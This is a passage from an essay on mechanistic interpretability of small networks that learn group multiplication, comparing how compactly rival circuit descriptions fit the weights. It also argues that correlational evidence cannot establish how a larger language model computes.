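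In this dispute, the criterion shows why neither simplicity nor faithfulness is enough alone. For example, we can compare descriptions of a complete five-vector circuit for S₅ with 25 neurons by counting how many numbers each needs, rather than how many bits.

| Description | Numbers needed | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| List of all weights | 9,000 | every weight |
| Coset tests | 175 | every weight |
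| ρ-set circuit | 4 | every weight, up to the scale of each neuron |
| GCR | 1 | idealised logits, but no neuron's weights |

(The coset description needs five coset values and two output weights per neuron, assuming that the right input has the same values with opposite signs.)

GCR is the shortest description and would be the best one if an explanation only had to match the logits roughly, but it can't reproduce the neurons. The coset description can, but it treats each neuron separately, repeating the same five values 25 times. The ρ-set description is much shorter because it specifies that the neurons share these values. In networks where the vector a varies, each neuron may need its own four coordinates. That would take 100 numbers instead of 4 and remove most of the ρ-set description's advantage over the coset description.

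The table doesn't count the description of the irreps and subgroups of S₅. A mathematician already knows them, but anyone else would have to learn them first. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and split complexity into a part that depends only on the model and a part that depends on the person interpreting it. They can compute the first part but not the second. Splitting a model into simpler components therefore improves the explanation only if it reduces the first part by more than it increases the second. The user also chooses the error limit, so two researchers could apply the criterion correctly and prefer different explanations. The proposal is theoretical, and Gauderis and colleagues have not tested it on group networks.

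### Claims made without these advantages

Stander and colleagues had every input, exact mathematics and hundreds of networks to compare, but they still found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident about their conclusions. Researchers studying a large language model usually have only a sample of inputs, one model and no complete list of possible features.

Evidence of the kind offered in 2023 therefore can't establish a mechanism in a larger model. Researchers might find that a component of a language model correlates with a concept, and that removing the component harms performance on related tasks. In the group networks, results like these were compatible with three different mechanisms, even when researchers had checked every input. They justify the claim that the model contains and uses certain information, but a claim about how the model computes that information needs separate evidence.

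This doesn't mean that explanations of larger models are wrong. The correlations that Chughtai and colleagues reported also appeared in later networks, and all three teams essentially agree on how the sign neurons work. More data wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake, since the shortage of neurons was visible in a single network.

Group multiplication may also be an unusually confusing case. Irreps and cosets are closely related mathematically, so the same weights can fit explanations based on either. Rival explanations of other tasks may be easier to tell apart. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results on small networks may not carry over to large ones, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear must show why. Sharkey and colleagues add that focusing on toy models can favour methods that fail in more realistic settings.

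How much the missing mechanism matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A reliable correlation may be enough to check whether a model contains certain information, but predicting what the model will do on untested inputs is harder. In a complete ρ-set circuit, testing one input pair is enough to know the result for all of them, but this isn't true if a neuron is missing. Someone who mistook the incomplete S₃ circuit for a complete one could test it on x = y = e, see the right answer score highest by the full margin, and conclude that the network never fails. S₃ has only 35 other input pairs, so testing them all would reveal the error.
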